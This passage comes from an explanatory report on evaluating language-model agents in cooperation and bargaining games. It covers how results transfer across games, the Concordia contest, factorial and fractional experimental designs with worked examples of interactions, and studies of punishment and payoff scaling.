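A prediction can fail when the number of rounds changes, even if the payoffs stay the same. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at similar rates in the ninth round, 56% and 54%. In the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Opus's rate was 57% and Gemini's fell to zero. A tester who had watched only the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect this difference.

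Reasoning also seems to affect cooperation differently in longer games. In Li and Shirado's single-round games, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3. In Affonso's mostly ten-round games, R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (37% compared with 31%). Turning on reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without it and 39.3% with it) and little to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because careful reasoning about self-interest favours defection in a single round but can favour cooperation when the other player can respond. The studies also differ in prompts and opponents, so the number of rounds may not fully explain the difference.

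Li and Shirado saw behaviour shift during repeated play too. They put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began near its single-round cooperation rate of about 95%, and o1 began near its rate of about 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until their rates were nearly equal and the group's overall rate had settled below 50%. The single-round results predicted the opening moves well but did not predict the final cooperation rates.

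### Held-out scenarios in Melting Pot and Concordia

The studies so far compare scores across games that the researchers chose in advance. Held-out tests for games that mix cooperation and conflict began with Melting Pot, a benchmark that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021 for agents that learn by trial and error. It tested whether agents could cope with new co-players and scenarios. Smith and colleagues extended the approach to language-model agents in the Concordia Contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

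The contest separated an environment, meaning the rules of a situation, from the background players in it. There were five environments:

- **Reality show:** contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.
- **Pub coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to meet in the same one, and a pub may be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate prices.
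- **Labour action:** workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- **State formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Each scenario combined an environment with background players and ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they kept cooperating with a few outsiders present. In visitor mode, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved and adapt to them.

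For two months, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it. The results therefore show how well that code carried over to the held-out scenarios when used with a weak model. Agents built on today's much stronger models might do better.

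The average agent scored 0.43 in the held-out scenarios, where 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. Only five entries did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". The organisers ranked entries by Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons between agents. The top five and the baseline then played each other in a final. The entry ranked first before the final came last by Elo and fourth by three other ranking methods, while the entry ranked fourth won. The earlier ratings had been close, so chance may explain some of the change, but even among the best agents, the earlier ranking was a poor guide to how they would do against each other.

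Before the contest, the organisers labelled each environment with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in environments whose labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues don't report scores from the public scenarios alongside the held-out ones, so we can't tell how much of this weakness came from the move to new scenarios. Agents may have been just as poor at persuasion during development.

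The effects of the labels are also hard to separate from those of the environments. Only the reality show had the label for following conventions, and only pub coordination had the coordination label. A low score in the reality show could come from weakness in any of its four labelled skills, or from something else about that environment.

Some of the held-out background players, unlike those in development, were not inclined to cooperate. But the held-out scenarios only varied the five published environments, so the contest supports claims about new variants and new co-players within known environments, not about how an agent would do in a new environment. Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents generalise well across different environments, but their evidence is that few did well across five environments that entrants could prepare for.

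### Transfer within a family and across families

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, compared the two kinds of transfer directly. They predicted human behaviour by having a language model play the participants. They used three families of games: public goods games, three-player bargaining over coloured chips, and a money-request game in which each player receives the amount they ask for, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player.

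One language model read the records of past participants and scored each person from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they cut contributions after others free-rode. A second model played the game with these profiles in its prompt. For each family of games, the researchers chose the feature that most improved the match with human results, then tested it on new participants under new rules. In bargaining, for example, they chose the feature using games with two or three types of chip and tested it on games with four.

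They measured the match with the score

S = 100 · (D₀ − D) / (D₀ − D_h),

where D is the distance between the simulated and human distributions of results. D₀ is the same distance for an uninformed guess, such as picking allowed actions at random, and D_h is the typical distance between two samples of people. A score of 0 is no better than the uninformed guess, and 100 is as close as another human sample would be.

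| Game family | Most useful feature | Score with that feature | With all features | With no profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Withdrawing after others behave badly | 65.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | Proposing trades of many chips | 77.5 | 53.1 | 40.5 |
| Money request | Responding to the payoffs | 73.5 | 70.8 | 12.2 |

Within each family, a single feature carried over well to new rules, but transfer between families was much less reliable. In every family, the best predictions came from that family's own records. Profiles from another family sometimes helped and sometimes made predictions worse than having no profile. Transfer between two families could help in one direction and hurt in the other, so success in going from bargaining to public goods would not show that the reverse works.

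The table suggests why. A habit of proposing large trades helps predict bargaining but has no obvious counterpart when the only choice is how much to put into a pot. The study doesn't conflict with the cooperative phenotype, because it compared different groups of people rather than following the same people from one game to another. People who give more than others in one game may still do so in the next, even if a description drawn from the first game is a poor basis for simulating the second.

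### Predicting how the developer's agent will bargain

The developer's record of cooperation is most useful for predicting behaviour in other games that offer a similar choice, in a similar prompt, over a similar number of rounds. It gives some reason to expect the agent to trust other players, though exceptions can be as large as LLaMA's. It gives almost no basis for predicting whether the agent will punish, or what it will do in the last round of a longer game if the tests had only one round.

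The evidence doesn't settle whether a more cooperative agent demands less when bargaining. A developer who has tested an agent on dilemmas would learn more about how it bargains from a few dozen bargaining games than from another 200 dilemmas. If the agent demanded little in those games, the developer still wouldn't know whether it would do the same with different stakes, opponents or information.

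## How does a factorial design separate payoffs, information and opponents?

A tester can study how stakes, information and opponents affect an agent by starting from one standard game and changing one factor at a time. Each comparison is easy to interpret, but it shows a factor's effect only when the others stay at their starting levels. A factorial design combines the levels of different factors, so the tester can also see interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

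### Changing one factor at a time

Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, uses rabbits to illustrate an interaction. An experimenter who tries an empty hutch, then a doe alone, then a buck alone gets no young rabbits. Only the fourth combination, a doe and a buck together, produces a litter.

In Box's industrial example, engineers at the bearing maker SKF tested every combination of three factors at two levels each: the heat treatment of the inner ring, how closely the outer ring curves around the balls, and the design of the cage that holds them. Raising the first two together made the bearings last five times as long. Manufacturers had made similar bearings for decades, and Box thinks they probably missed the improvement because engineers changed one factor at a time.

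Tests of language models often have the same gap. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each agent chooses every round to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game in war. In the baseline, where two agents played without messages and didn't know the number of rounds, 65% of games ended in war. The rate was 81.3% with a third agent, 100% when the agents knew there were exactly ten rounds, and 42.5% when they could send public messages.

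The results cover four of the eight possible combinations, so they don't show whether messages would still prevent war if the agents knew when the game would end. If the effects added, messages would lower the war rate in games with a known end from 100% to 77.5%, but the true figure could as easily be 100% or 40%. The effects can't add in every combination, because the war rate with three agents and a known end would then be 116%.

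### Main effects and interactions

The following example is invented. An agent plays repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the tester varies three factors at two levels each:

- **Temptation (T):** the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator is low or high.
- **Record (R):** the agent's moves will be visible to its future partners or hidden from them.
- **Opponent (O):** the current opponent retaliates after a defection or never retaliates.

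The agent cooperates 90% of the time in seven of the eight cells. In the cell with high temptation, a hidden record and an opponent that never retaliates, it cooperates 10% of the time.

A main effect is the average change in cooperation when one factor moves from its first level to its second:

T = (average with high temptation) − (average with low temptation).

A two-way interaction is half the difference between a factor's effects at the two levels of another factor:

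TR = ½ [(effect of T when the record is hidden) − (effect of T when it is visible)].

A three-way interaction applies the same step again:

TRO = ½ [(TR when the opponent never retaliates) − (TR when it retaliates)].

For this agent, average cooperation is (90 + 90 + 90 + 10)/4 = 70% with high temptation and 90% with low temptation, so T is −20 percentage points. High temptation lowers cooperation from 90% to an average of 50% when the record is hidden and has no effect when the record is visible, so TR is ½(−40 − 0) = −20. Against opponents that never retaliate, high temptation changes cooperation by −80 points with a hidden record and 0 with a visible one, so TR is ½(−80 − 0) = −40. Against opponents that retaliate, TR is 0, so TRO is ½(−40 − 0) = −20.

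The halving puts all seven effects on the same scale. Each effect is the average of four cells minus the average of the other four, and the signs in this table show which cells belong to each average. An interaction's sign in each cell is the product of its factors' signs in that cell.

| Temptation, record, opponent | T | R | O | TR | TO | RO | TRO | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
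| Low, visible, retaliates | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 90% |
| High, visible, retaliates | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 90% |
| Low, hidden, retaliates | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 90% |
| High, hidden, retaliates | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 90% |
| Low, visible, never retaliates | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 90% |
| High, visible, never retaliates | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 90% |
| Low, hidden, never retaliates | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 90% |
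| High, hidden, never retaliates | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 10% |
| **Effect, in points** | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | |

The bad cell has a plus sign in every column, so this one cell produces three main effects, three two-way interactions and a three-way interaction, each equal to 70 − 90 = −20 points. A report that "high temptation lowers cooperation by 20 points" would be correct as an average, but temptation makes no difference in three of the four combinations of the other factors and lowers cooperation by 80 points in the fourth.

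NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, writes results like these as a linear model. With +1 and −1 for the signs, the model is

cooperation = b₀ + b₁T + b₂R + b₃O + b₁₂TR + b₁₃TO + b₂₃RO + b₁₂₃TRO.

Here b₀ is the overall average, 80%, and each of the other coefficients is half the corresponding effect, or −10. In the bad cell, all seven terms equal −10, so the model predicts the correct 80 − 70 = 10%. According to the handbook, analysts often omit the three-way term for simplicity. The prediction for the bad cell would then be 20%, which is still a clear warning. Omitting all the interactions would raise it to 50%.

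A tester who changed one factor at a time from the first row of the table would run only the four cells with at most one plus sign among T, R and O. All four show 90%, so the tester would miss the bad cell. A tester who started from the bad cell would find that changing any one factor raises cooperation by 80 points, and might wrongly conclude that each factor has a large effect everywhere.

### Running half the cells

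A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only a chosen subset of the cells. With three factors, a tester can run only the four cells with a plus sign in the TRO column, which include the cell with 10% cooperation. Average cooperation is then (90 + 10)/2 = 50% with high temptation and 90% with low temptation, so the tester reports a temptation effect of −40 points when the true effect is −20.

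T and RO have the same signs in these four rows, so any calculation of one is also a calculation of the other. The reported −40 is the sum of the two effects, −20 for T and −20 for RO. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Running more games wouldn't separate them, because even a million games in each of the four cells would still give −40.

If the tester runs the other half, the agent cooperates 90% of the time in all four cells, so every estimated effect is zero and nothing the tester changes appears to matter. In those rows T and RO have opposite signs, so the estimate for T is actually T − RO, which is −20 − (−20) = 0.

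Running both halves removes the aliasing. The two estimates of the temptation effect are −40 and 0. Their average, −20, is the true temptation effect, and half their difference is the true RO interaction. A tester who has run only one half can notice a problem only if that half contains the bad cell. In that case, the three main effects are all −40 around an average of 70%, so a model without interactions predicts 130% cooperation in the cell with low temptation, a visible record and a retaliating opponent, which is impossible.

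The resolution of a fractional design, written as a Roman numeral, shows which kinds of effects can be aliased with each other. It is the smallest sum of the orders of any two aliased effects, where a main effect has order 1 and a two-way interaction has order 2. The half with four cells has resolution III because it aliases T (order 1) with RO (order 2). At resolution IV, main effects can be aliased only with interactions of three or more factors, but two-way interactions can be aliased with each other. At resolution V, two-way interactions can also be aliased only with interactions of three or more factors.

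NIST gives an example of a resolution IV design that uses eight of the 16 cells for four factors. The sign of the fourth factor is the product of the signs of the other three. Suppose the tester adds messages between players as a fourth factor. The eight cells still include every combination of temptation, record and opponent, so the bad cell is among them. But the sign for messages is the same as the sign for TRO in every cell, so the tester would report that messages lower cooperation by 20 points even if they made no difference to the invented agent.

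In the same design, the interaction of temptation with record is aliased with that of opponent with messages. The tester could separate them by running the other eight cells. For a tester interested mainly in one factor, such as temptation, NIST describes a method that needs only four more cells. The tester repeats the four low-temptation cells with high temptation, leaving everything else the same. The resulting 12 cells separate each two-way interaction involving temptation from all other two-way interactions.

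Choosing a resolution means assuming that interactions above a certain order are small enough to ignore. That assumption fails for the invented agent at every resolution, because its three-way interaction is as large as its main effects.

### The cost of more factors and levels

A full factorial design has one cell for each combination of levels. Three payoff orders, three payoff sizes, two record settings, three horizons, messages on or off, and six opponents make 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 648 cells. Playing 20 games in each cell takes 12,960 games.

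Fractional designs can greatly reduce the number of cells to run. Eight factors with two levels each have 256 cells, but NIST's resolution V design needs only 64 to estimate the average, the eight main effects and the 28 two-way interactions. Leaving out a quarter of those 64 in a particular pattern leaves 48. A tester who only needs certain combinations to appear, and doesn't need to separate their effects, can use a covering array, which often takes fewer runs.

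Testing each factor at only two levels keeps a design small, but it can't detect a curved effect. If an agent cooperates 90% of the time when the stakes are very low or very high, and 50% of the time in between, a design with only the two extremes shows no effect of stakes. Giving all eight factors a third level raises the full design from 256 cells to 6,561.

Large designs also tend to leave little data in each cell. Tewolde and colleagues crossed games, cooperation mechanisms such as contracts, and match-ups between six models, and ran most combinations three times, for a total of over 50,000 decisions. They base their conclusions on averages over many combinations because three runs may be too few to judge any single one. For example, an agent that defects half the time has a 1/8 chance of cooperating in all three runs.

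A factorial design uses each game in more than one comparison. With 200 games split evenly across the eight cells of the invented example, the main effect of temptation compares 100 games with 100 others, and the tester can use the same 200 games to estimate every other effect equally well. A one-at-a-time design would split them across four cells, so each comparison would use only 50 games against 50.

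### Why interactions usually need more data

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains the figure in the title in two steps. He measures an interaction as the full difference between two effects, without halving it. In a balanced experiment with N observations and a standard deviation of σ within each cell, the standard error of a main effect is

2σ/√N,

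and that of the interaction is

4σ/√N,

because each of the four averages in the interaction uses only a quarter of the data.

He then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, high temptation might lower cooperation by 25 points when the record is hidden and by 15 when it is visible. The main effect is the average, 20 points, and the interaction is the difference, 10 points. Because the interaction is half the size and has twice the standard error, its ratio of size to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Measuring it with the same relative precision therefore takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

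The multiple depends heavily on the second step, which is an assumption. If the two effects are 30 and 10 points, the interaction is as large as the main effect and needs four times the data. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice as large as the main effect and needs no more data. The invented agent is an example of this last case. With 25 games in each of its eight cells, each of the seven effects of −20 points has a standard error of about 4 points, so the tester would easily detect them all.

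*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit at Cambridge, argues that interactions are as easy to detect as main effects in a balanced experiment with two levels per factor. The argument assumes that both have equal coefficients in the linear model, so it doesn't contradict Gelman. Estimates for single cells are still less precise, because each uses only part of the data.

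How strongly the factors interact for a given agent is an empirical question, but a tester planning an experiment should probably allow for small interactions. Gelman calculates that a study with just enough data for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Interactions that do reach statistical significance in such a study will be overestimated, on average by a factor of more than three. If three-way interactions are in turn half the size of two-way ones, again measured as full differences, detecting them takes 256 times as much data as detecting a main effect.

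Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar example. If detecting an effect takes 100 people in two groups, showing that a second factor reduces that effect by 70% takes 800 people in four groups. The blog also warns against inferring an interaction because an effect is significant in one condition and not in another. Suppose temptation lowers cooperation by 20 points with a hidden record and by 12 with a visible one, each with a standard error of 8. Only the first effect is significant, but the two differ by 8 points with a standard error of about 11, which is no evidence of an interaction.

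### Choosing factors in a game

Payoffs can vary in size or in order, and a tester should treat these as separate factors. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which changed the size of the payoffs but not their order. They crossed these stakes with three models and two languages. Chupilkin's prompts ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, partly because numbers might encourage the models to do arithmetic on one particular set of payoffs. His experiment therefore does not show how payoff size affects behaviour.

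Changing a single payoff can alter the ranking of the payoffs or the players' best joint strategy in a repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting on a cooperator pays 3, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. If the tester lowers the 3 to 1.5, the game becomes a stag hunt. If the tester raises it to 5, the ranking stays the same, but in a repeated game two players can earn more by taking turns to defect, which pays each an average of 2.5 per round, than by always cooperating. A "temptation" factor with levels of 1.5, 3 and 5 would therefore compare three different strategic problems.

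To isolate the effect of information, the tester has to specify who knows what. Chupilkin's games lasted at most ten rounds in every condition, and only what the agents knew about the length changed. The 35-point rise in war is therefore an effect of knowing when the game would end, not of the game's length. The agents also wrote a message in every condition, but the other agent saw it only in the communication condition, so the answer format can't explain the difference between the conditions with and without communication. A comparison of one-round games with ten-round games would be harder to interpret, because the number of rounds affects both what the agent expects and whether anyone can respond to its moves.

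Opponents can be fixed types, such as "always defects", or a sample from a population. With fixed types, the tester learns how the agent behaves against those opponents and can hold their strategies constant while varying everything else. If the opponent is another language model, raising the temptation to defect may also make that model defect more. The measured effect then combines the agent's reaction to the payoffs with its reaction to the change in the opponent's play.

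A sample of opponents can support a claim about the population it came from, but, as with game families, playing more games against the same few opponents is no substitute for sampling more of them. If the effect of temptation varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effect over four sampled opponents has a standard error of at least 20/√4 = 10 points, however many games are played against each.

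A model's ranking can also depend on the mix of opponents. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff of six models against an even mix of all six. After a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common, it ranked second from last.

### Combinations that can't be run or that change the game

In the invented example, a hidden record is one that future partners won't see. If "hidden" instead meant that the current opponent couldn't see the agent's moves or work them out from its own payoffs, a hidden record couldn't be combined with an opponent that retaliates after defections. Tewolde and colleagues faced a similar limit. They crossed their other mechanisms with fixed match-ups between models, but couldn't do this with their reputation mechanism because it requires players to change partners every round.

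Some combinations are possible but turn the game into a different one. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects on a cooperator to give that player 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting on a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so a rise in cooperation may show only that the agent can follow its incentives.

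The number of players is difficult to vary on its own. In a public goods game with a doubled pot, each dollar returns 50 cents to the giver in a group of four but 25 cents in a group of eight. The tester can keep the giver's return at 50 cents by quadrupling the pot in the larger group, but each dollar is then worth four dollars to the group instead of two. No design can hold both returns constant when group size changes, so the tester has to choose which one to hold constant and report the choice.

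Chupilkin counted a game as a war if at least one agent attacked, so adding a third agent could increase the number of wars without any agent becoming more aggressive. But the share of agents that attacked at some point in their game also rose, from 49% with two agents to 62% with three, which suggests that the way wars were counted doesn't fully explain the increase.

When two factors have levels that can't be combined, the tester can merge the factors into one whose levels are the possible combinations. For example, if an opponent can't retaliate against hidden moves, the merged factor has three levels: visible moves with retaliation, visible moves without it, and hidden moves without it. The tester can compare these three but can't estimate the interaction between visibility and retaliation, because the formula uses all four cells.

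## How strongly do the features of a game interact?

If the features of a game act separately, a tester who knows the effect of each one can add those effects to predict the result of an untested combination. If the features interact strongly, one that helps in one game can hurt in another. The most thorough evidence on which case is more common comes from an experiment with people.

### Punishment in 360 conditions

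In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) studied when groups do better if their members can pay to punish each other. Most earlier studies had varied only one or a few features of the game at a time, and their results conflicted. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 together, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on contributions, whether players could chat, and whether they could see each other's earnings. Punishment was also one of the 14, and the conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

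Even with two levels per feature, a full factorial design would have had 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells. The researchers ran 360 conditions, in which 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions. They chose the first 320 with a method that spreads points evenly over a space of many dimensions, and ran each of these once. To check their findings, they drew 20 new pairs of conditions at random and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

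Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. But punishing costs money to both sides, so higher contributions don't always leave the group better off. The researchers measured welfare by

normalised efficiency = (E − E_defect) / (E_coop − E_defect),

where E is what the group earned, E_defect is what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and E_coop is what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything and nobody had punished or rewarded anyone. On average, punishment lowered this from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop could be chance (p = 0.056).

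The effect varied widely around those averages. In the first wave, it ranged from a 43% gain (0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% loss (0.78 to 0.44). These figures come from conditions that ran only once, sorted into 20 clusters of similar settings. In the second wave, the effect ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. This range is more reliable because the researchers ran each condition several times.

Even the second range is probably wider than the true spread, because the largest and smallest of 20 noisy estimates are usually extreme partly by chance. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for 37% of the variation in the measured effects, and sampling error for the rest. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole spread, however, since a test on both waves together gives p = 0.019.

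### Two interactions with punishment

Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups that can chat establish norms early and then rarely need to punish, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. A researcher who compared short and long games only in groups that couldn't chat would have missed this effect.

Another interaction involves where players' money started by default. In some games it started in their own accounts and they chose what to contribute, while in others it started in the common pot and they chose what to withdraw. Starting in the pot made punishment work better when players could move any amount, but worse when they had to choose between all and nothing. The average effect of the default is therefore a poor guide to its effect in either kind of game.

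Both are three-way interactions. The effect of punishment depends on game length, which is a two-way interaction, and chat changes that relationship. The study also describes a role for a fourth feature, whether players could see each other's earnings. When they could, starting with the money in the pot helped less under one contribution rule and hurt more under the other. That pattern would appear if visible earnings lowered the effect by the same amount under both rules, so it doesn't require a four-way interaction.

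To rank the features, the researchers shuffled each one's values in the validation data and measured how much their best model's prediction error rose. Shuffling chat raised the error by 60%, the default by 18% and game length by 11.5%. Shuffling the ratio of a punishment's impact to its cost barely changed it. These percentages measure everything a feature contributes to the predictions, including all its interactions, so they can't be used to work out the size of any one interaction.

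### Predicting 20 new settings

A better guide to the combined importance of interactions is how much they improve predictions. The researchers fitted models to the first wave and predicted how efficient groups with punishment would be in the 20 new settings. They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the result in setting i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average from the first wave. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the old average scores 0.

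| Predictor | R² in the new settings |
|---|---|
| Elastic net with all two-way interactions | 0.53 |
| Ordinary regression without interactions | 0.38 |
| Average forecast of 500 laypeople | 0.05 |
| Average forecast of 53 experts | 0.02 |

An elastic net is a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting. The ordinary regression has neither interactions nor shrinkage, so interactions alone may not explain the gap of 0.15 between the two. No individual among the 553 people did better than the elastic net. However, its lead over the experts' average forecast is uncertain because there are only 20 settings, and the 95% interval for the difference in typical error just includes zero.

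The model predicted how well groups did with punishment, and one of its inputs was how well groups with the same settings did without it. Its R² of 0.53 therefore also doesn't mean that it explained half of the variation in the effect of punishment. Some of the differences between settings come from how the score is calculated. For this task the researchers used earnings as a share of what full cooperation would pay, so a group that contributes nothing scores 0.5 if the pot doubles contributions but 0.25 if it quadruples them.

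The 20 new settings were all public goods games, with the same 14 features and the same ranges as the first 320. The result therefore shows that a model can predict outcomes for new combinations of features within one family of games. It doesn't show how well the model would do in a bargaining game, or in a public goods game with 50 players.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number changes neither the best choice nor the ranking of outcomes. If an agent cares only about the stated payoffs, this scaling should have no effect on its choices, either alone or in interaction with other features of the game. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, after Huynh and colleagues had used three.

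Two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. The researchers crossed the multipliers with six models, five prompt languages and the four ways of telling each player "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They ran every combination ten times, which made 12,000 pairs of players. The main analysis excludes one model because its provider had labelled it a preview, which leaves 10,000 pairs.

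Every model's cooperation rate changed with the multiplier. The average rate ranged from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for a typical model. The researchers also decomposed the variance in cooperation across the 250 combinations of model, language and multiplier.

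| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Payoff size | 5.8% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Model × payoff size | 17.9% |
| Model × language | 17.0% |
| Language × payoff size | 3.6% |
| Three-way interaction and sampling noise | 8.7% |

The two-way interactions add up to 38.5%, far more than payoff size and language contribute on their own. Most of that comes from differences between models. When the researchers left out Grok, payoff size had no significant effect common to the other four models, although it still affected each of them. A tester therefore can't assume that a new model will respond to larger payoffs as older models did on average.

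A developer testing one agent holds the model fixed, so the interaction between model and payoff size becomes part of that agent's response to payoff size. Regrouping the table's rows this way attributes 43% of the variance within models to payoff size, 34% to language, and 23% to their interaction plus sampling noise. For a typical model in this study, adding the separate effects of payoff size and language would therefore reproduce at least three quarters of the variation. Grok strongly affects this result too, and without it the interaction's share, including noise, rises to about a third.

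The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, so some of the differences attributed to language may come from that contradiction.

Averaging over the persona instructions hides the largest interaction in the study. The next table shows how much more a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. It separates the two smallest multipliers, at which no payoff in the prompt was above 1, from the other eight. In the last two columns, these two groups are the levels of a single factor, and the interaction is halved as before.

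| Model | Payoffs up to 1 | Larger payoffs | Main effect of persona | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 | −1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 | −6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 | −12 | 34 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 | −80 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 | −37 | 7 |

All figures are in percentage points. In three of the five models, the interaction is larger than the main effect. A developer who tested the "cooperative" instruction on Gemini with ordinary payoffs would see it raise cooperation by 22 points, but it lowers cooperation by 46 points when payoffs are below 1.

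Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the "selfish" instruction at every multiplier. Han and colleagues think the story may explain this, because a suspect told to be cooperative could decide to cooperate with the interrogators. They don't know why the size of the numbers matters. Perhaps models rarely see payoffs below 1 and process them differently.

### Mechanisms, games and co-players

Tewolde and colleagues ran an experiment that crossed games, mechanisms and models. Besides contracts, they tested three ways of sustaining cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, changing partners but showing each player's record, and mediation. In mediation, players can let a third party decide for them, using a rule everyone knows in advance.

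The study's averages show some interactions. The next table gives payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoffs after the simulated selection of better-scoring models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
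| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection lowered payoffs slightly when there was no mechanism and raised them by 0.40 under repetition, so the effect of the mix of players depends strongly on the rules. Repetition looks clearly worse than contracts in the equal mix but about as good after selection.

The benefit of a mechanism also depended on the model. Switching from repetition to mediation raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average payoff from 0.62 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.50 to 0.24, because GPT-4o often failed to use the mediator. We calculate that the mechanism accounts for about 75% of the variance in the published averages for the six models, the model for 7% and the interaction between them for 17%. This calculation includes a baseline with no mechanism and two versions of the reputation mechanism. The 17% is probably too high, because it includes sampling noise.

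Mechanism and game also seem to interact. The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. In the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed made it rational for each player to delegate if the others did, but most models' contracts succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. In the public goods game, mediators' success rate was about 22% lower than in the trust game, while 94% of contracts made cooperation a best choice whatever the others did. A tester who tried both mechanisms in only one of these games could easily have picked the wrong one for the other game.

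### Opponents and information in live games

Another language-model study provides less evidence about interactions than these do, although it appears much larger. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on GLEE, an online platform for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The agents played 298,357 games in 15 days. Zhang and colleagues sorted the opponents into profiles and found "competitive-hardline" behaviour in 45% of negotiation games but only about 10% of the others.

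Those games are observational data, not a crossed experiment. A separate trial tested the effect of information, with 334 games of each type. In eligible games, an agent either had or lacked access to a coded summary of the situation and the opponent's behaviour so far. Access raised the agent's score by an estimated 2.5 percentile points in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion, but all three 95% intervals include zero. The differences between these estimates, which would measure the interaction between information and type of game, are even less certain.

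The trial could not show whether information helps more against some opponents than others, because each type of game used a single target profile. In persuasion games, the estimate was negative when the information changed only the agent's choice of strategy, and positive when the information could also change the message or purchase. The second estimate compared two complete policies, so the gain, if real, may not come from the information alone.

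### Three regularities from engineering

Statisticians who plan factorial experiments often rely on three regularities. Sparsity means that a few effects account for most of the variation. Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way ones. Heredity means that an interaction is more likely to be large if its factors have large main effects. *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) found support for all three in 113 data sets from published experiments.

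Fractional designs depend on hierarchy. Heredity supports another common way to save runs, which is to look for main effects first and then study interactions only among the factors that showed a main effect.

Averages in the game experiments roughly follow the hierarchy principle that features' separate effects tend to be larger than their interactions. In the public goods study, a regression without interactions achieved an R² of 0.38, and the best model that included interactions reached only 0.53. In the payoff study, the separate effects of language and payoff size account for most of the variation within a typical AI model.

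The heredity principle, that factors with small main effects rarely interact, fits less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with payoffs up to 1 and 42% with larger ones, and the main effect of its persona was about one percentage point. A tester who screened for main effects would probably have dropped both factors and missed an interaction of 21 percentage points.

### Should strategic behaviour follow them?

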